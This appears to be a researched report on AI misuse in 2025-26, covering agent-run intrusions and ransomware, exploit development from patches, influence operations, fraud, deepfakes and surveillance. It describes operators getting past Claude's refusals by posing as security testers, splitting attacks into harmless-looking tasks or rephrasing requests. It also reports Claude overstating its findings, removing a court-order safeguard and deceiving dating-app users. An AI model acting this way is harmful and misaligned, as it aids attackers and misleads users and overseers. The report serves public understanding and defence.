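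People chose the targets. The group's own software then divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and prepared a way in. The work then stopped until a person approved the break-in. People also decided whether to use stolen passwords on sensitive systems and which data to take. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the person spent two to ten minutes. Copying and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the person five to 20 minutes.

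Claude is trained to refuse to help with attacks. The operators got round this by claiming to work for security firms testing a client's defences, a common and legal service. Each small job also looked harmless on its own. The attack's persistence eventually led to its detection.

Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of requests that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. This figure measures the share of activity, not decisions. Ordinary scanning software has long performed far more operations than the person who starts it. People did the remaining 10–20%, which included choosing the victims and approving every escalation, and the attack would not have happened without those decisions.

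There are other reasons for caution. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used freely available tools and built few of its own. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other security teams would need to check its account. The company also sells AI, which it recommends as a defence.

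These points weaken the claim that AI replaced a team of skilled hackers, but the operation still partly succeeded. Spies do not need to get into all 30 organisations, and Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use. The case is good evidence that by late 2025 a state-backed group could run several intrusions at once with little human labour.

### JadePuffer

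Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money for the key needed to read it. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026), who works for the cloud security company Sysdig, described what he considers the first documented case of an AI agent running such an attack from beginning to end. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer.

The agent got in through a known flaw in a server that ran software for building AI applications. It searched that machine for passwords and keys, then moved on to its real target, a database server at another organisation. It encrypted 1,342 records of settings, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

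A person had to start the agent and set up the outside machines that it reported to. That person most likely chose the target too, because the agent already had the administrator's password for the database server. Clark found no sign that the agent had stolen the password during the attack and does not know where it came from.

The victim could not have recovered the settings even by paying, because the agent created a random key, displayed it once and neither stored it nor sent it anywhere. This undermines the extortion, since victims pay because they expect to get their data back. According to a comment in its code, the agent had already copied the databases elsewhere, but Clark found no evidence of this. Clark also cannot tell whether the attacker controls the payment address. It is a working account that has received about 46 bitcoin, but it is also a standard example in Bitcoin's technical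 documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data.

Sysdig gives several reasons for its claim that an AI directed the attack. The code contained long explanations of each step, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and sent a working 15-line correction 31 seconds later. It also acted on ordinary written text that someone had planted on the first machine, which suggests that Sysdig was running that machine as a decoy. The explanations show only that AI wrote the code, and a person could have pasted it in. But that person would have found it harder to make corrections so quickly, particularly across more than 600 commands. Clark could not see the agent's instructions, so outsiders don't know how much a person had planned in advance.

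Other security specialists were calmer, as the title of Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) suggests. Clark concedes that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated. One of the main weaknesses dated from 2021, and another was a default key that the server's owners had never changed. Updating the software and keeping the database off the public internet would have stopped this attack.

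That is only partly reassuring, because the internet is full of neglected servers. Many were safe because breaking into them wasn't worth a skilled person's time. This is the trade-off between scale and quality that Brundage and colleagues described. An agent that costs a few dollars to run can make these servers worth attacking, and Clark notes that it costs the attacker almost nothing if it runs on a stolen AI account. Sysdig later reported that the same attacker had moved on to ransomware designed to destroy AI models.

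### The hacking cases of 2026

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's fourth report on misuse, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It includes fraud, propaganda and weapons work, but its first chapter, also one of its longest, is about hacking.

In the most serious of these cases, a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard used Claude at nearly every stage of a spying campaign. The US government links Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the group sent deceptive messages, hijacked hotel Wi-Fi and took over WhatsApp accounts to reach Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats. It also built a system that detected when security software recognised its malicious programs and rewrote them until they escaped detection. *Anthropic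 caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that the group targeted more than 20 organisations. Anthropic also stopped activity that it linked to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for attacks on large companies.

In most of the hacking cases, AI agents carried out the reconnaissance, break-in and theft while people set targets and reviewed results (The Indian Express, *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks*, 2026). GTG-1002's method had evidently spread to criminals and individuals within a year. Anthropic concluded that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals (CyberScoop, 2026).

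The evidence supports a somewhat narrower conclusion. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and novel, and acknowledges that they are not typical misuse. Martin points out that the company gave no overall figures on the scale of misuse, although this time it did publish technical traces that other security teams can use. State agencies also have things that an AI model cannot supply, including informants, time and protection from arrest. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers mostly used AI to speed up familiar work, and rarely for new kinds of attack.

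Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI agents to work together, rather than by their technical skill. The analysis doesn't cover attackers who ran open-weight models on their own machines, though at least some exist. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) mentions that researchers at the security company Dream uncovered an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August that used open-source AI agents. Happe and colleagues cite a similar attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

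These cases mainly involve governments and malicious users, often both at once. Anthropic's list of offenders includes no wealthy individuals, but it does include companies that sell spyware, and wealthy individuals could buy an intrusion from such a company instead of organising one themselves.

None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, even though attackers had strong reasons to want them. Anthropic's restrictions on those models may have worked, or the people who got access may have hidden it better. Anthropic's own records aren't enough to tell which.

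### More than 100,000 recorded flaws

Public counts of vulnerabilities are an indirect measure of whether hacking as a whole has become more common, which individual cases cannot show. The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, attributes most of the increase from 2025 to AI.

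People usually report software flaws so that developers can fix them. A higher number of recorded flaws can therefore mean that software is getting safer. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so AI does not seem to have made the average flaw more dangerous.

But even if the share stays the same, security staff have more exploited flaws to deal with. If 1.4% applies to both years, attackers exploited fewer than 700 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The true number for 2026 is probably higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers reported in the autumn.

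Finding flaws has also become much easier than repairing them. Anthropic keeps a public record of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 that were marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible, so about 4% had a recorded fix. Some repairs may be missing from the record, and many of the flaws may be minor. But a person still has to read each report, confirm the problem, change the code without breaking anything else and release an update, and volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone depends on.

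Well-staffed software projects can use AI to search for their own flaws, as Mozilla did when it used Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the change over a few months to better models and to better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. AISI spent two weeks using AI models to look for faults in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones.

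### Patches that help attackers

Repairing a software flaw can briefly put users at greater risk. Open-source projects such as Firefox work in public, so their repairs are often visible before users receive the update. During this period, called the patch gap, attackers can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Until recently few people could do this, because turning a repair into an exploit took rare expertise.

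Three experiments from 2026 show how fast that changed. They used different tasks, so the results are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Who can use it | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's customers | Exploit Firefox flaws, in several hundred attempts | Two crude exploits for about $4,000 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Turn 18 Firefox patches into exploits | Eight working exploits |
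| GLM-5.3 | Anyone | Turn Firefox patches that had not reached users into exploits | Working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each |

After the first experiment, Anthropic concluded that its model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The two exploits worked only in the company's test environment. In the second experiment, Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The model produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. On the same Firefox patches, Opus 4.6 produced only one exploit, so the improvement did not come from an easier test. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit within an hour of the patch's publication, 18 days before users could install the repaired version.

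The third experiment matters most for misuse, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI trends, ran the model on machines with no internet connection. It built web pages that could read files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that the same approach failed against Chrome, though they think a stronger model might succeed.

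For a criminal who wants to attack thousands of people, $1,000 is a small expense. The patch gap also exists in phones and home routers, where updates can take much longer to arrive. Readers of *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a post on the security expert's blog Schneier on Security, discussed several ways developers could shorten the gap. Projects could prepare repairs in private, release updates continuously, or block attacks on the network before users have installed the repair. Preparing repairs in private would reduce the openness that lets outsiders check the code.

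### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Attackers and defenders can use the same models, so AI's effect on security depends on who uses them first and who can act on the results. *The zero-days are numbered*, by the browser maker Mozilla, argues that defenders can now win decisively. According to Mozilla, developers of important software never expected to remove every flaw and only tried to make exploits too expensive for most attackers. Mozilla reasons that if AI can find nearly all the flaws an expert could, developers can remove them before release, leaving few for attackers with the same tools to find.

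Mozilla's argument holds only if the supply of flaws runs out. A commenter on the Schneier blog asked how long a project would have to do only security repairs to catch up with what AI models can find, and nobody has a general answer. New code also brings new flaws, and AI now writes code very quickly. The argument is strongest for a single program with a paid security team and updates that install themselves. It has little bearing on a hospital that runs ten-year-old equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

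Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain in the short term, even if AI later gives small organisations security testing they could not otherwise afford. An attacker needs to find only one weakness that a defender has missed. Hacking also costs little to start, unlike biological weapons, which require a laboratory. Happe and colleagues add that asking a person to approve each step does not stop deliberate misuse, because a criminal will approve the attack. The operators behind GTG-1002 approved their own attack.

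Open-weight models can also be much cheaper for attackers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that a full attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's model got less far, but for the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could use it for about 70 attempts against easier targets. Its safeguards did little to stop AISI, which asked again when the model occasionally refused a puzzle. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, refused none of its hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

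### What six or seven months can buy

Defenders' main advantage is time, because OpenAI and Anthropic let only registered organisations use the models that are best at exploiting flaws. While access is restricted, those organisations can look for weaknesses that most attackers cannot yet find as easily. This head start lasts roughly until an open-weight model catches up.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag |
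|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, puzzles | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Between GPT-5.4 (March) and GPT-5.5 (April) | 6–7 months, as of October |

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as Opus 4.6, which supports the first estimate. The longer lag on the simulated network may mean that open-weight models are worse at keeping up a long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 of the 32 steps and then got stuck. AISI considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. It also found that the lag had shrunk since 2025, when it was between six and ten months for most of the year.

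Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measure the lag differently from AISI, which explains much of the apparent difference from AISI's puzzle results. AISI measured the time between the releases of two similar models. Lee and Barry took the best closed models that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched on 16 October and measured how old they were on that date. GLM-5.3 had already been out for some weeks, so its lag would be about five months if measured from release to release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models of October, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

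Z.ai's own figures were more favorable, with GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A high score on one test can easily make a model seem closer to the frontier than it is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, as a precaution, Z.ai gave selected security partners the model first and held back the weights for two weeks. That is enough time to warn people, but rarely enough to fix much.

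Whether six months is enough depends on the software. Developers have to find and repair a flaw, and users have to install the repair. In the following example, which uses invented figures, attackers get a model that can find the flaw six months after defenders get one.

| Software | Months to find | Months to repair | Months until most users install | Total | Position when attackers catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
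| Browser that updates itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Safe for 3 months already |
| Company database | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Exposed for 2 more months |
| Home router | 2 | 3 | 24 | 29 | Exposed for 23 more months |

Two extra months of restricted access would make no difference to the browser and very little to the router, but they would protect the database completely. The patch gap increases the risk for the slower products, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. For most organisations, installing updates faster would therefore help more than a longer delay before open-weight models catch up.

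The calculation also assumes that attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, but GTG-1002 and the suspected Russian group used closed models available to ordinary customers. They used deception to get past the safeguards or evaded them for a while. Restricting a model to a short list of approved organisations is a better barrier, because an attacker has to get onto the list or steal an account from an organisation on it.

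A government can get onto that list openly, and an intelligence agency with early access could use the same months to break into other countries' systems, with an advantage few of its targets can match. The delay that protects the public from criminals also gives approved users the kind of exclusive access Forethought warns about. How they use it depends on the conditions attached to their access and on whether anyone checks that they comply.

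## Fraud and covert political campaigns in company and police records

Successful deception can leave fewer traces than a break-in because the victim may never discover it. Most of what outsiders know about AI-assisted deception comes from AI companies' published reports on customers they have banned and from victims' complaints to the police. The companies can see how someone used AI but rarely learn what happened next, while the police learn about the loss but often cannot tell whether AI was involved.

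### How a company catches a covert user

An investigation usually starts when automated checks flag a customer's requests or an outsider sends a tip. Besides hacking cases, Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to change opinion or politics. Two of the nine were discovered through tips, one from a group that investigates Russia's Wagner mercenaries and one from OpenAI.

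Investigators read an account's requests to the model and look for other accounts with the same network addresses or habits. They also search the web for text that matches the model's output. If they find no match, they know that someone asked for propaganda but not whether it was published.

They then have to work out who is behind the accounts. Iranian propagandists disguised their location but named their employers while talking to Claude. About 70 fake news sites attracted attention when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic traced the sites to a French advertising agency. Social media platforms can help too. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) describes a supposed American freelance writer whose Instagram account was based in Iran.

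Finally, the company bans the accounts, adjusts its automated checks and passes evidence to other companies and to governments. But a ban may only slow an operator down. One man in Bangladesh who produced fake news for an opposition party rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

These methods catch only people who use the company's own service and give themselves away. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages, so one company may see only part of the work. In one case from that report, the operator continued with other tools after ChatGPT refused to help, according to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*. As with hacking, the reports also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model. Nobody knows how many users go undetected, and those who are caught are probably more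 careless than the rest.

The companies also have their own interests. In June 2026, OpenAI exposed a network of accounts linked to China that was probably spreading false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data, so the company was investigating people who had attacked it. Outsiders can sometimes check such findings. In August, OpenAI reported that Russians were using ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts. The CFR, an American foreign policy institute, then found that the Burke Institute listed at least three current and former CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it.

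### A research centre and seven invented journalists

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns that hid behind people and organisations that looked independent. The first was a Russian campaign targeting Latin America through the Social Research Center, a front that claimed to study the Indian diaspora there. The operators controlled it through an invented woman called Mia Clark. They hired local people to interview experts and write reports, apparently without the workers knowing who employed them.

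AI did little of the campaign's public work. The center's staff wrote much of what it published, and the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write forged leaks and scripts for fake recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

Some of the forgeries drew official denials. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group circulated a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water and declare a state of emergency. The government denied this, according to 24 часа's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report. The operators also claimed to have used a fake official email address to persuade schools in Ecuador to hold a ceremony of loyalty to the president and to Erik Prince, founder of the military contractor Blackwater.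 Главком's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, a Ukrainian account, mentions matching stories in the local press and a denial from the education ministry.

In the most successful forgery, the operators posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school did so. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who said they supported Bandera from entering Poland, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

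OpenAI could check these episodes against public sources, but it could not confirm everything the operators claimed. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for. A confirmed denial shows that officials thought a rumour was worth answering, but not how many people believed it.

OpenAI did not name the organisation responsible. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's propaganda network, far more often than about any other Russian group. Anthropic separately linked Politology to the man behind the case it reported in the Central African Republic, which makes the operators' connection to Politology somewhat more credible.

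The second campaign was Iranian. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the war between the United States and Iran, and had it draft emails pitching the articles to editors. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen real outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though far fewer people may have read the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish.

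The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian. These typically drew views, likes and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators overstated the comments' success in their reports by using a misleading formula.

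### Why more text rarely means more readers

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined OpenAI as an investigator. Its six categories run from Category One, for content that stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six, for operations with effects such as a change in policy. The table compares some of the operations from the two companies' reports.

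| Operation | What it produced | How it tried to reach people | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian front in Latin America | Research, forged letters and recordings | Schools and news outlets | 5 |
| Iranian invented journalists | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen real outlets | 4 |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | An FM station and local news outlets | 4 |
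| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | 3 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Its own fake news sites and accounts on X | 2 |
| Iranian comments | Batches of short comments | Social media accounts | 2 |
| Kenyan political marketer | Batches of 50 posts | One platform | 1 |

The French agency published about 90 times as many articles as the Iranians placed but reached a lower category. The Iranian articles and comments make a better comparison, because the same people produced both with the same model. The comments' rating comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The articles went further than the comments because editors with existing readers accepted them. Nimmo made the same point to Michigan Public (2024),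 saying that AI did not solve the propagandists' main problem, which is distribution.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much a conversation with a chatbot changes the views of people who have already agreed to talk. Most of these operations failed earlier, because hardly anyone saw them. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spread, so it cannot show whether the successful operations changed anyone's mind.

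Reach is also a poor measure when an operation targets only a few people. One operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, drafted testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, taking care not to mention the Emirates in either speech. Another, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. This operation also built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. Anthropic placed it in Category Two, but exposure could be dangerous for anyone it profiled.

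Several operators ran campaigns as a paid service. The French agency's sites changed political sides, apparently depending on the client, and Anthropic could not identify its customers. A company in Istanbul built a system of about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, and it received a request for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Firms like these can conceal who is behind a campaign, and a wealthy individual could hire one as easily as a government could.

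### Propaganda written for machines to read

Propagandists can also try to influence chatbots' answers. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year, although its sites had few human visitors. The group suspected that the network was mainly targeting the software that gathers text for search engines and AI training.

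In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. But a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that only about 8% of 416 answers from four chatbots cited the network, and 5% repeated its claims. The chatbots mostly cited it when asked about obscure subjects on which reliable outlets had published little.

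The two tests used different questions, so both results may be right. They suggest that flooding the web with false stories works best on topics with few other sources, and that chatbots can avoid much of the problem by declining to answer from weak sources. Neither test could show whether the false stories came from the models' training data or from a live web search, which is easier to correct.

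### Police files and weapons software

Anthropic's surveillance cases involve governments more directly. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component writes a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the step that required a court order. Anthropic closed the account, but this did not stop the system, because the agency runs it on its own machines with a local AI model.

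In China, a single operator used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a religious movement the government bans. The template included a heading for anything officials could use to pressure the person. Anthropic thinks this operator did work that once took teams of analysts. In another case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but complied when the user rephrased the request and named ten private citizens for the police to control.

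These cases support part of Forethought's argument, because they show repressive offices using AI where they would otherwise need more staff. But people still ran every office, and Anthropic does not know whether the dossiers led to arrests.

The weapons cases involved small teams that already had some expertise. Russian freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select a target, including a person, and detonate without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded parts of it onto circuit boards. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to help write guidance software for a rocket. The rocket appears to have failed its test flight, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that either team fielded a working weapon.

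### What the FBI counted in 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public, published its first figures on AI in April 2026, covering 2025 complaints that refer to AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the AI figures, and PPC Land gives the totals.

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
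| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 |
| Those that refer to AI | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 |

AI therefore appears in about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses. The average loss is nearly twice as high when AI is involved, but that does not show that AI makes fraud more profitable. Investment scams account for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and these scams cause large losses with or without AI. Growth in AI-assisted fraud can't be measured from these figures because the FBI has no earlier count for comparison.

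The true total could be much higher or somewhat lower. The FBI acknowledges it may be too low, since a victim who believed a cloned voice may never learn it was a clone. If only one victim in five noticed AI and mentioned it, losses would be about $4.5 billion. Many victims also never complain, as AARP, an organisation for older Americans, points out. But some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was advertising a fake AI trading program. If half of them did, losses from AI-assisted deception would be under $450 million.

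### Voices, faces and dating apps

A short recording is enough to clone a voice. Some programs read typed text aloud in the cloned voice, while others convert the fraudster's speech in real time, so the fraudster can answer questions. The caller usually describes an emergency, demands secrecy and asks for a payment that the bank cannot reverse. ASIS International reports that the FBI considers panic an important part of the method, because frightened people act quickly.

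People are poor at recognising cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners accepted a clone as the real person's voice about 80% of the time and identified AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A family that can't spot a clone can still protect itself by hanging up and ringing the person's usual number.

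Video scams more often target companies. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The police said everyone else in the meeting was fake, and they believed the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage. Requiring confirmation of large transfers through a second channel would probably have stopped the fraud.

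AI can also keep up a deception for weeks. Anthropic found a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, where about three in four profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the messages. The apps charged for messages and told users everyone was human. The studio paid real people to make video calls, which the personas could not make. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness, and the model noted the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

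Those apps reached more people in two weeks than the number who mentioned AI in reports to the FBI in a year. Most of the users probably lost small sums, did not know they had been talking to software and never considered reporting it to the police. Police figures miss almost all fraud of this kind. They also omit failed attempts and the distress of people who lost no money.

### Sexual images made without consent

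A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic, nearly always of women. Making a deepfake then took some skill and many pictures, but "nudify" services can now produce a fake nude from one photograph of someone fully dressed.

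Many users of such services are children. South Korean police arrested 682 people for sexual deepfake crimes in 2024, and 548 of them were teenagers. Thorn, a child protection charity, surveyed 1,200 young Americans in 2025, and one in 17 said someone had made a fake nude image of them. Arrest figures don't measure how common the practice is, because victims may be ashamed to report it or may not know that the images exist.

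Malicious users don't always need specialist tools. In the winter of 2025–26, users of X publicly asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI restricted the feature after regulators and governments objected, a step the maker of an open-weight image model could not have taken.

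### Attackers who asked a chatbot first

Police have found chatbot conversations in the records of several violent attackers. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given only information already available on the internet, along with warnings. US prosecutors said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosives.

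These cases do not show how much chatbots helped the attackers. Chatbots are so widely used that some attackers will have consulted one, just as earlier attackers used search engines, and police files rarely record whether the answers made a difference. There are no national statistics on such cases.

Companies sometimes see warning signs before an attack. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia for conversations about violence. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then relaxed its criteria for contacting the police. Under the looser criteria, officers will also be sent to people who were writing fiction or voicing anger they would never act on, and OpenAI has not published enough to show how often that happens.

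### When people dismiss a true recording

As fakes improve, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend".

Politicians and companies have already tried to cast doubt on recordings by saying AI may have made them. In September 2025, Donald Trump told reporters that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI. His staff had already treated it as genuine. In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that Elon Musk had made certain recorded remarks about the company's driving software, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public.

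Experiments suggest that the tactic can work against written reports. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno presented more than 15,000 Americans with reports of real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. When people had read about the scandal, the claim won back more support than apologising or staying silent. It had little effect when they had seen a video. The researchers collected their data between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so the claim may now work against video too.

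Fakes may also make people doubt news in general. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions did not fool many viewers, but they left more of them unsure what to believe. Those who were unsure trusted news on social media less. The study used only one video and surveyed people immediately, so it is weak evidence of lasting distrust.

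Courts, unlike the public, can have people questioned under oath about whether recordings are genuine, as the judge in the Tesla case proposed for Musk.

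## Studies of government surveillance

Anthropic found people in Mali and China using its model to compile dossiers for officials, but it could not learn whether the dossiers helped either government stay in control. Economists have studied whether surveillance technology has that effect by comparing places that bought more of it with places that bought less. Other researchers have followed individual systems from purchase to daily use. Nearly all of this work concerns governments, although private companies build many of the systems and sometimes own the cameras.

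### What AI adds to surveillance

Long before they had good AI, governments could collect more data than they could examine. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was gathering communications records in bulk. Ball (2026) recalls in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the agency struggled to justify the programme to Congress and could point to only one success, catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. London, similarly, has cameras across the city, but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

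Face-recognition software removes part of this bottleneck. It converts each face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for people on a list, and alerts an officer when the match is close enough. Police can then use one network of cameras to search for thousands of people at once. The software makes mistakes, and according to The Bulwark's *How Authoritarians Will Use AI*, it makes more with women, children, old people and people with darker skin.

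Other software links records to names. Ball explains that people may have tied an anonymous social media account to their real name and home address by connecting it to a shop for a discount or using it to log in to a delivery service. Companies sell such records in bulk, and US agencies buy them legally.

Language models can also summarise millions of messages and sort the writers by attitude, which no police force had enough staff to do. Censors can use the same ability. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a Chinese system that spans government and private companies and now relies on powerful AI.

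Ball imagines all this working together against Americans who protest immigration raids. The FBI's AI personas join the protesters' private chat groups, software matches usernames to real identities, and cameras alert the police when particular people arrive. The scenario is hypothetical, but Ball argues that all the technology it needs already exists. That is plausible for each part, though nobody has shown publicly that the combined system would work reliably against a large movement.

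### Protests and police purchases in China

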